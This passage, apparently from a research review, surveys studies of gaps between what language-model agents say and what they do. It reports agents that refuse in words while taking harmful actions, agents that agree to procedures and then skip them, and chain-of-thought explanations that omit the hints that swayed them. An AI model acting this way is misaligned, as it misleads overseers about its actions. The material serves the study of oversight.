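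This is only partial evidence against the idea that agents' promises are empty. Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their moves, not whether the moves matched the messages, so an agent that always promised to cooperate and always defected would count as perfectly steady. Most of the drop in switching came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched moves in more than 90% of rounds when there were no messages. Switching fell by only 14.5 points in Gemma 2 and 8.3 points in Falcon 3. Some of the effect may not depend on what the messages mean. When Lorè and colleagues replayed the decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, the text steadied Falcon about as much as the real message had. For Qwen, it had a little over half the effect of the real message.

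Unsteady play also distorts adherence rates. An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, whatever its text says, will score 50% on both "always cooperate" and "always defect". A swap test would correctly show that neither text had any effect.

### Instructions and refusals

An agent can also refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and sent them requests in five languages for plainly harmful office tasks, such as filtering out female job candidates. Of 194,400 trials, 16,822 included a substantive tool call, meaning one that could do more than look something up and had at least one real argument. A judge model found that in 8.57% of these cases the agent took the harmful action while refusing or objecting in its reply. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting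 that it was illegal.

A few models account for much of the problem. The rate was 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout (137 of 272 cases) and 37.55% for Llama-3.1-8B (of 1,603 cases). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls on the harmful requests, so no rate can be calculated for them. Gemini completed all 110 of the legitimate tasks that Bonás and colleagues used as a comparison, so lack of skill doesn't explain why it made no such calls.

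The 8.57% amounts to about 1,440 cases, or 0.7% of all trials. The count is uncertain because one of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases by hand and disagreed with a third of the judge's labels of this kind. Adjusting for the judge's errors, Bonás and colleagues put the rate at 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%.

The same benchmark includes a swap test, in which every request ran under two system prompts. One added a short block telling the agent to weigh requests carefully, refuse harmful ones and explain why. Agents took the harmful action in 2.76% of trials with the block and 13.64% without it. Text of this kind clearly changes behavior, even though some agents' replies contradict their actions.

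The agents in Shin's experiments agreed to a procedure and then skipped it. Six models had to check fifty files. Under the default wording, they agreed to read the files one at a time in at least 90% of 60 sessions but did so in none. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to between 90% and 100% in four of the models, but only to 10% in Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o stayed at zero.

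The 0% result is ambiguous because Shin reports the default instruction only as "check these files". Unless the task description also told agents to check one file at a time, a batched call broke no instruction. Other results suggest that compliance depends heavily on the situation. When Shin removed the batch tools, compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, and a single correction during the session fixed the behavior in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Agents recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions that asked for it, but masked personal data before analyzing it in only 4% of sessions that asked for that. The masking task had no batch tool, so batch tools can't fully explain the noncompliance.

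### What text alone can reveal

Shin also argues that nobody, human or machine, can detect the gap from text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *B* be the agent's behavior, *Y* its written reply, and *F* the verdict of an auditor who sees only the reply. Then:

I(*B*; *F*) ≤ I(*B*; *Y*)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The auditor can't learn more about the behavior than the reply contains, but the right-hand side can be greater than zero.

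Suppose an agent complies in half of its sessions, and its replies quote a detail from every file in 80% of the compliant sessions and 20% of the others. An auditor who judges compliance by the quotations will be right 80% of the time, and each reply carries about 0.28 of the one bit needed to know whether the agent complied. If every reply is instead the same sentence, "Yes, I opened each file", it carries no information about compliance, and an auditor who reads it can do no better than guess. The inequality holds in both cases, so it can't show which one describes real agents.

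Shin's formal result concerns the residual, the part of behavior left over after the best possible prediction from the text. By this definition, an auditor can't recover the residual from the text, but its size has to be measured.

Shin's own measurements don't settle this, because the sample is too small to tell whether the replies carried a little information or none. Nine people read the replies from 29 sessions, and the majority recognized none of the 15 compliant ones. Six AI judges scored 40–53% on average on the same sessions, and 60% at best. Answering "compliant" every time would have scored 52%, and the best judge beat that by only about two sessions. Shin instead compares the scores with 33%, the rate for guessing among three categories.

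In *Lumen-bench*, a refusal was good evidence, though not proof, that the agent did no harm. About 177,500 trials involved no substantive tool call. Even if agents refused in only half of those, fewer than 2% of all refusals would have come with a harmful action. An operator can use text to decide which sessions to check first, and then check them against the log.

A separate theorem in Shin's paper is meant to show that a gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The proof shows that some policies with the same reward behave better than others, but not that training will produce one that behaves badly.

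### Values

Inherited personas often consist of values, which are harder to check than instructions. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model rated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral toward each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote the advice, and a judge model identified which values the advice supported or opposed.

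The match between ratings and advice was weak. Rakshit and colleagues scored it with macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the three possible ratings so that a common rating can't dominate. The four models they tested scored between 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random labels and 1 for a perfect match. When the models reasoned through the dilemma in four written steps before answering, the score fell for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewriting the finished advice to fit the stated values helped more than correcting the reasoning.

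The "actions" in this experiment are also text, since the models only gave advice. The scoring is harsh too, because advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral on it. A model that endorses ten values but has room to express four will seem to have dropped the rest. Still, the results for individual values are informative. GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but its advice matched its ratings on them little better than chance. If a model endorses a value in nearly every case, knowing that it did so doesn't help much in predicting what it will do in a particular one.

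### The same text on a new model

Operators often replace the base model and keep the files. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects behavior. They wrote a persona with four principles, including that rules are non-negotiable, and a memory of three times the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. They loaded both into three open-weight models and gave the models 96 multiple-choice scenarios from regulated fields. Before each scenario, the agent said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option, received an objection, and chose again.

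An independent model rated the agent's stated commitment from 1 to 5. Every run scored 4 or 5, including those without the persona and memory. The table shows how often each model then broke its commitment and how much the inherited text changed compliance.

| Model | Runs with strong stated commitment | Runs that then broke it | Change in compliance due to persona and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 2.9% | +5.8 points |
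| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 5.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 6.2% | −0.2 points |

Only Gemma's change was larger than chance could easily explain. GLM followed policy in 93.8% of runs with the persona but did just as well without it, so the persona doesn't explain that high rate. The task's own rules stayed in the prompt throughout, so the test measures only what the persona and memory files added. These files helped Gemma most when someone argued that a rule didn't apply, raising compliance by 10 points.

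Replacing one model with another changed compliance by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek. The change between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the agent that its backend had changed and that it should hold to its documented identity made no significant difference on any model.

Every agent gave the same strong commitment, so the text, at least as measured on the 1-to-5 scale, carried no information about which agents would break their commitments. A question about a specific rule might have drawn more varied answers. Kang and colleagues also used a single benchmark and a single judge, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With 480 runs in each condition, they could easily have missed effects smaller than about three points.

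Suppose half the agents in a population carry the persona and memory, and payoffs rise in proportion to compliance. Based on Gemma's figures, the text would explain about 1.5% of the variance in a single decision, so by the *r*² formula only about 1.5% of the selection on compliance would reach the next generation. If payoffs instead depended on average compliance over a hundred independent decisions, luck would largely average out and the share would be about 60%. On GLM, the estimated share would be close to zero in either case.

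### When gaps are small and when they are large

The percentages in these studies can't be ranked because they measure different things. The 8.57% in *Lumen-bench* covers only cases with a substantive tool call, and the 56.6% in the promise games covers announcements the models didn't choose to make. What the text instructs agents to do is a better guide to whether they will follow it than these percentages are.

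The gaps between text and behavior were small when the text named an available move or a simple threshold and nothing else in the prompt conflicted with it. They were larger when the text asked for something the base model tends to avoid, such as real greed, or when following it took several steps of inference. Compliance also fell when the agent had a quicker way to finish the task, and announcements did little to constrain agents when the prompt told them to maximize their payout.

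That last conflict is a particular risk in populations selected by payoffs. The agents in the arithmetic markets never learned how they were paid, so they had no reason to ignore their prompts for money. Agents that know their payoffs, and whose text also asks them to give up some of that payoff, are in much the same position as the players in the promise games. An operator should test these agents in situations where following the text lowers their payoff, because a gap between what the text says and what they do may not appear anywhere else.

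## Checking whether agents describe their own behavior accurately

In some populations, a successful agent writes down how it played, and its successors inherit that account. An accurate account can pass on whatever earned the payoff, including behavior that the agent's own strategy text never mentioned. People often misjudge why they acted, and the experiments that showed this also suggest how to check an agent's account.

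### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, without consulting any memory of how they decided.

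Their best evidence is a comparison with outsiders. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and rated the applicant on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating, while outsiders who hadn't seen a file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders again did about as well. The two groups' answers also correlated with each other, at between 0.77 and 0.99.

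Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An agent's account of its own behavior should meet the same standard. "I cooperated with cooperative partners" may be true, but if anyone would guess that about an agent on the same base model, it doesn't help a successor repeat what made this agent more successful than the others.

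The human evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because researchers cited it widely but no experimental program was continuing its work.

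### Self-ratings

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares what 24 models reported about their altruism with what they chose. Each model rated its agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that it is important for people to act generously even if nobody would ever know. Each model also had to choose between two options in 17 scenarios, three times each. On average, the models scored 77.5% for altruism on the questionnaire and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 24 rated themselves more than five percentage points above their behavior. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, scoring 89% on the questionnaire but choosing the altruistic option 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B rated itself 17 points below its behavior.

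The two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. A model that gave a mildly altruistic 5 to every item would score 67% without having predicted how often it would choose the altruistic option. In the scenarios, the model also had to advise a friend, and some of the "selfish" answers are sensible advice, such as waiting for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger, or keeping $100 instead of donating all of it. Andric acknowledges that advising others differs from choosing for oneself. It would have been better to ask each model how often it would pick each option in the same scenarios.

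As with say-do gaps, how much agents overstate their altruism on average matters less for selection than whether the more altruistic agents also describe themselves as more altruistic. In the shuffled population from the earlier calculation, agents gave 50 or 20, with a mean of 35, and those that gave 20 earned twice as much. Suppose successors now inherit agents' accounts of their own behavior and do exactly what the accounts describe.

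| Accounts | Written by agents that gave 50 | Written by agents that gave 20 | Successors' mean giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Overstated by 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Half the real difference | 42.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| All the same | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Suppose accounts differ by *m* for each unit of difference in behavior, and a successor's behavior changes by *k* for each unit of change in the account it reads. If errors in the accounts are unrelated to payoff, the part of selection that reaches successors is *m*·*k*·*S*, where *S* is −5, as before. This replaces the *r*² formula because agents write their accounts after they act, so they can record even behavior that first arose by chance.

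If every agent overstates its giving by 10, *m* stays at 1, so selection still lowers giving by 5, but the overstatement raises it by 10. If the successors also overstate by 10 in their own accounts, giving rises by another 10 before selection acts.

In Andric's data, self-ratings and behavior correlated at 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66. This means self-ratings differed by about 4 points for every 10 points of difference in behavior, though the true figure could be zero. The data also compare different models, and agents that share a base model may differ much less in how they rate themselves.

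### Influences that explanations leave out

When an agent is asked why it acted, its explanation may omit what caused the behavior. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in a prompt. If the model's answer changes, they check whether it mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues such as an expert's suggested answer. These cues swayed the models' answers without appearing in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

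*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews that work and a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then used the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each type, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on who or what does the scoring. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

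*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) scores the chain of thought and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced a model. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the chain of thought in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. A successor that inherited only the final answers would see no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about 12% if it inherited the reasoning. The counts are based on keywords, so a chain of thought that mentions a hint only to dismiss it would still count. The prompts didn't ask the models to list their influences, and a direct request might have produced fuller answers.

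Models acknowledge some influences much less often than others. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models solving math problems acknowledged leaked answers in 1–3% of cases, but correct hints given as equations in more than 80%. A model has to work through an equation in its written reasoning, while it can use a leaked answer without mentioning it. An agent that copied a partner's move may similarly leave that out of its account.

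### A correct method that its author did not use

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum while the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens.

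Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do mental arithmetic without that guide. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who draw their explanations from a shared stock of plausible causes. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so its arithmetic may involve more than the two paths.

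If a successful agent in one of the arithmetic markets wrote this explanation for its successors, they would inherit a correct method that the agent did not use. The agent's earnings would be evidence that its internal shortcut works, but not that carrying works, because it never tried carrying.

Whether this matters depends on how a successor uses the text. If it also answers without written steps, it will probably use the same internal paths as its parent, because they share a base model, and the inherited explanation will make no difference. If it writes out the carrying step by step, it may be more accurate than its parent on five-digit problems and do well where the operator fines mistakes. But where the operator charges for tokens, the extra writing could bankrupt it, because the inherited text describes a more expensive method than the one that made its parent profitable.

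An unfaithful explanation can therefore be a good instruction even when an accurate one would be useless. "Estimate the sum while separately finding its last digit" describes what the model did, but a successor that tried to follow it in writing might add less reliably than one that carried the 1.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Models can report some facts about themselves that outsiders find hard to guess. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. They trained each model on examples of its own behavior, and trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. On new kinds of question, Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o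 was the stronger model overall. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions shifted toward the new behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) finds a similar effect for explanations. After training on fixed explanations of its original behavior, a model can give explanations that track how that behavior has since changed.

Before the special training, the models predicted their own behavior no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but models still struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also questions the comparison, because two models with different training may differ in how well they predict Llama for reasons unrelated to introspection.

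In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The examples never described the tendency in words, but the models could then report which tendency they had. Models trained to write insecure code could also state that their code was insecure.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended this approach to detailed preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options that differed on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos based on ceiling height and four other attributes. The researchers randomly set how much weight each character gave each attribute, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They estimated the weights the models actually used from 5,000 new choices, and asked the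 models in separate sessions to report those weights.

Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

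These results show that models' self-descriptions can contain information about their behavior. But reported weights accounted for only 25% to 30% of the variation in actual weights before the extra training, and about 55% after it. The tendencies also came from training, whereas the agents in an evolving population usually share one trained model and differ only in their texts. If an agent accurately reports the base model's tendency to take risks, its successors already have that tendency.

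An agent may not need introspection to describe its own behavior. Plunkett and colleagues kept the models from seeing their earlier choices, but an operator can give an agent the record of its moves and ask it to write an account from that. A separate model could also write an account from the same record. Whether the agent's account would be better depends partly on whether the agent has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider can't get.

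Recent results on that question conflict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage for self-explanations over explanations by other models. An operator has little reason to assume that an agent describes its own behavior best, and can easily have an outsider write a second account for comparison.

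### Whether accounts help predict behavior

An operator usually can't see inside a model, so the most practical check is whether an account helps someone predict what its author will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models this way on seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, in which at most two details differed, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

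(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanation misled its readers.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes questions to 6% on moral dilemmas. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer.

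In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A successor that inherited the stated principle would have behaved differently from its parent in the second case.

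In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people as well as models were better at predicting a model's answers to follow-up questions after reading its explanation. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker model acting as reader and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, so the gains may be different for current models.

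Better-sounding explanations aren't necessarily more useful. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on detailed explanations of their behavior, the new explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong. They also show how to check such a prediction directly. Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code containing the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, and the proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" misled it. Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30 attempts.

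The agent can also propose the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to an input that would change their answer, then gave them the edited input. Larger models were much more likely to find an edit that worked. In the donor game, an agent could name the smallest gift from its partner that would make it give more, and the operator could try that gift.

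### A test for inherited accounts

An operator can combine these methods to test an agent's account of its behavior before passing it on. Suppose an agent plays the donor game by giving two-thirds of whatever its partner gives. In its recorded games, the partner always gave 6 and the agent always gave 4. The operator asks the agent for an account, then tries new partners that give 3, 6 and 9. The agent gives them 2, 4 and 6.

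| Account | What a reader would predict | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| "I matched my partner" | 3, 6, 9 | 2 |
| "I gave 4 units each round" | 4, 4, 4 | 1.33 |
| "I gave about two-thirds of what my partner gave" | 2, 4, 6 | 0 |

The statement "I gave 4 units each round" is true of every recorded game but fails with new partners, so the test has to include situations where the possible rules lead to different choices, especially situations that successors are likely to face. Because the test compares choices, it can't detect a difference in method that never affects those choices. In the addition case, the operator would also have to compare token use or include sums hard enough that mental arithmetic and written carrying produce different mistakes.

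The operator should request the account after play has finished, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, asking for an explanation can change how well a model performs. In the new situations, the author should play from its original text and memory, without seeing its account. Otherwise it might follow what it wrote, which would make an inaccurate account look accurate.

Both choices and explanations can vary between runs, so the author should face each new situation several times. Repeated runs also show how accurate any prediction could be. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a reader who always knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have scored only 78%, because the model sometimes answered the same question differently. Its explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

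A reader should then predict the author's choices with and without the account, seeing the same sample of past moves each time. If the two conditions use different situations, the operator needs about 300 in each to show that a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is unlikely to be due to chance, and fewer if both use the same situations.

Good predictions show that the account contains the right information, but a successor may still fail to act on it. The operator should also give the account to several fresh agents, run them in the same situations, and compare their choices with the author's. Fresh agents without the account provide the baseline, as in the swap test.

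Finally, the operator should repeat the test with accounts swapped between agents. If another agent's account predicts an agent's choices as well as its own account does, the accounts describe habits the agents share, and selecting accounts by payoff will pass on little of what made some agents more successful. If each account works best for its own author, the operator can estimate how much of the effect of selection the accounts will transmit. For donations, this is *m*·*k*, the average difference in giving between fresh agents per unit of difference between the authors whose accounts they read.

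## Finding which parts of an inherited text change behavior

The tests so far have treated an inherited text as a single thing that an agent either follows or doesn't. But texts tend to grow as models revise them, and one clause out of ten may account for a successful agent's payoff. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the automatic prompt optimizer GEPA expanded a coding agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly with lessons about particular tasks. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which limited the same optimizer to small edits, found that it almost never rewrote the original prompt and instead added a long checklist of past mistakes to avoid. Reading such a text doesn't reveal which lines still affect what the agent does.

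### Ten generations of the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) evolved strategies for the donor game. Twelve agents with the same base model each wrote a one-sentence strategy and then played 12 rounds, starting with 10 units each. In every round, one member of each pair gave away any amount it chose, and the other received double that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and never met the same partner twice. Before giving, an agent saw what share of its resources the recipient had donated in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had donated one round earlier, and so on, up to three donations back. The prompt also included the agent's own strategy and an instruction to think briefly about how to apply it.

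The six agents with the most resources survived and kept their strategies. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then wrote their own strategies by modifying the ones they had read. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this process for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs became much more cooperative over the generations. Average final resources fell in all five GPT-4o runs, while several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved and then collapsed. In each model's best run, the average share that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. These figures overstate Claude's and Gemini's overall results because they leave out the runs that failed. The outcome may also depend on how a run starts. First-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54% in the Claude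 runs that became cooperative, and 44% and 47% in the two that didn't. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, and all three models date from 2024.

Vallinder and Hughes consider several explanations for Claude's success but do not isolate them, including generous first donations, selection in favor of generous agents, and a rewriting bias toward generosity. They also point to the strategies, which became more complex in all three models. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40% and then donate the average of the three donations it could see, kept between 10% and 70%. A tenth-generation strategy has about nine rules, with exact weights, a special case for stingy recipients, and a small random adjustment.

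### A rule that can never apply

The last rule in that tenth-generation strategy tells the agent to donate 7% more in the "final 14% of rounds". Vallinder and Hughes point out that this rule never takes effect, because agents don't know how many rounds remain. Another Claude strategy from the tenth generation raises its percentages every three rounds until round 15 and lowers them after that, although the game ends after round 12.

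Payoffs do little to remove rules that never operate. Such a rule doesn't lower its owner's payoff, so it can spread with the rest of a successful strategy, like the line about short messages in the earlier example. The newcomers saw strategies and scores but no record of play, so they could not tell that a survivor had never used one of its rules.

Vallinder and Hughes report what agents wrote and what they donated, but never compare the two. They use the strategies to support their claim that strategic considerations drove the rise in cooperation. The same rise could have come from agents that roughly matched generous partners and ignored most of the arithmetic in their strategies. The comparison would be easy for Claude, because the strategy and the visible donations determine the exact amount an agent would donate if it followed its strategy. Gemini's strategies, with their "moderate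 donation" and "dynamic forgiveness factor", are too vague for that.

In another of their experiments, cooperation rose less in the Claude runs when agents could see only one past donation instead of three, so the older donations seem to have affected behavior. But agents may simply have learned from them how generous the population was, so the result doesn't show that any agent applied the stated weights.

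### Ten-word personalities

Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, used much shorter texts. Each of 30 agents had a "gene", a description of its personality in about ten words. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 translated the gene into behavior in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Given the personality, the payoffs and both players' last two moves, the model output either cooperate (C) or defect (D). Those four moves can form 16 histories, so every personality became a string of 16 responses.

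Every agent then played every other for 20 rounds, and each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In 5% of cases, the model rephrased the gene in a more cooperative or more selfish tone, chosen at random. Suzuki and Arita ran 15 trials of 1,000 generations.

To save computation, Suzuki and Arita had the model produce the 16 responses only once for each gene and reused them for every later agent with the same wording. A successor with an unchanged gene therefore had exactly its parent's strategy, whereas in other populations the same text can lead to different behavior. But the successor also inherited any chance deviation in the stored responses. In a preliminary test that generated responses 50 times for each of the seven starting personalities, the more balanced ones behaved inconsistently. If a personality has an even chance of cooperating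 in each history, independently of the others, the share of C in a single string will typically differ from 50% by about 12 points.

Cooperation averaged 0.31 over the 15 trials. In a control experiment where the gene was the string of responses and mutation flipped one or two responses, cooperation averaged 0.50. This doesn't prove that inheriting text makes populations less cooperative, because the experiments also used different kinds of mutation. Random flips push a string toward half cooperation even without selection, while rephrasing a personality does not. Llama's interpretation also limits which strategies the personalities can produce. Even the most cooperative starting personality cooperated only about 70% of the time.

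The paper gives identical response strings for two personalities, "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth" and "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs." If the strings are right, selection by payoff can't favor either text, and only chance would decide which one spreads. The texts could still matter later, since rephrasing them might lead to different descendants. But the match may be a misprint. Suzuki and Arita describe the second personality as almost all defections, while its printed string has six cooperative responses out of 16. They also report that the second personality brought down a cooperative population that the first had only occasionally invaded.

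Suzuki and Arita then ranked the words in the genes by how the agents carrying them behaved. Most of the results fit the words' meanings. "Fosters" and "harmony" went with cooperation, and "trampling" with mutual defection. But "caring" and "genuinely" ranked high for successfully exploiting a cooperator, which they trace to personalities like "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings." The ranking can't show whether the words about caring encouraged the exploitation, reduced it, or merely accompanied the words about personal growth. Testing this would mean deleting the words about caring and generating the 16 responses again, many times.

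Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, evolved ten-word personalities for GPT-4 agents that could cheat on a test and punish one another. Over 40 generations, cheating became common in one of five trials and quickly died out in two others. Horiguchi and colleagues acknowledge that results from evolving language are hard to analyze and interpret.

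### Prompts that work without meaning what they say

Reading a text for its meaning assumes that the model responds to that meaning, and older models often didn't. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, after learning from a few examples. Some prompts asked the right question, while others put an unrelated remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences. The models learned just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction, and often as fast with a misleading one. Most prompts with no extra words worked far worse, so including some text mattered even when the model didn't respond to its meaning.

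The models could have learned the task from the examples alone, so this was a lenient test of bad prompts. When Webson and Pavlick gave no examples, T0++, the model with the broadest training on instructions, did respond differently to each kind of prompt, but it still scored surprisingly well with some of the bad ones.

Other researchers used computers to search for effective prompts. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies prompts made of numerical vectors instead of words. It hypothesizes that, for any text, some vector prompt translates back into that text but makes the model do an unrelated task almost as well as the best prompt for that task. The translation would then be a fluent but completely wrong description of what the prompt does.

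Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found strings of real tokens that look like nonsense but elicit much the same output as a normal prompt. The twin of "Describe the star formation process." is a garbled string that ends in "of stars efect". They compared outputs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every output is as likely under one prompt as under the other. The garbled prompt scored 4.4. GPT-4's readable guess at the original prompt, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3, even though it was closer in meaning. Many twins also worked on models they had not been optimized for. Of 100 twins found with the open model Vicuna, 75 got fully satisfactory answers from Gemini Pro and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

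Later work helps explain these prompts. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, edited ten-token prompts of this kind one token at a time. They could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing the model's output. Some of the remaining tokens were keywords related to the output, and only a few similar words could replace them. Others were fillers that the researchers could swap for many unrelated tokens but couldn't delete. A deletion test alone would therefore have made the fillers look meaningful. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that a model's internal activity clearly distinguishes them from natural text.

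Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that the nonsense comes from searching only for the prompt most likely to produce a given answer, which does not favor readable text. When they also scored each prompt by how probable it was as language, they got readable questions that worked nearly as well as the real ones, though they tested only a small model on short factual questions. Garbled strategies are also unlikely in a population whose texts are written by a language model, because the model tends to produce probable text. The greater risk there is fluent text in which some clauses have no effect, or an effect other than the one they describe.

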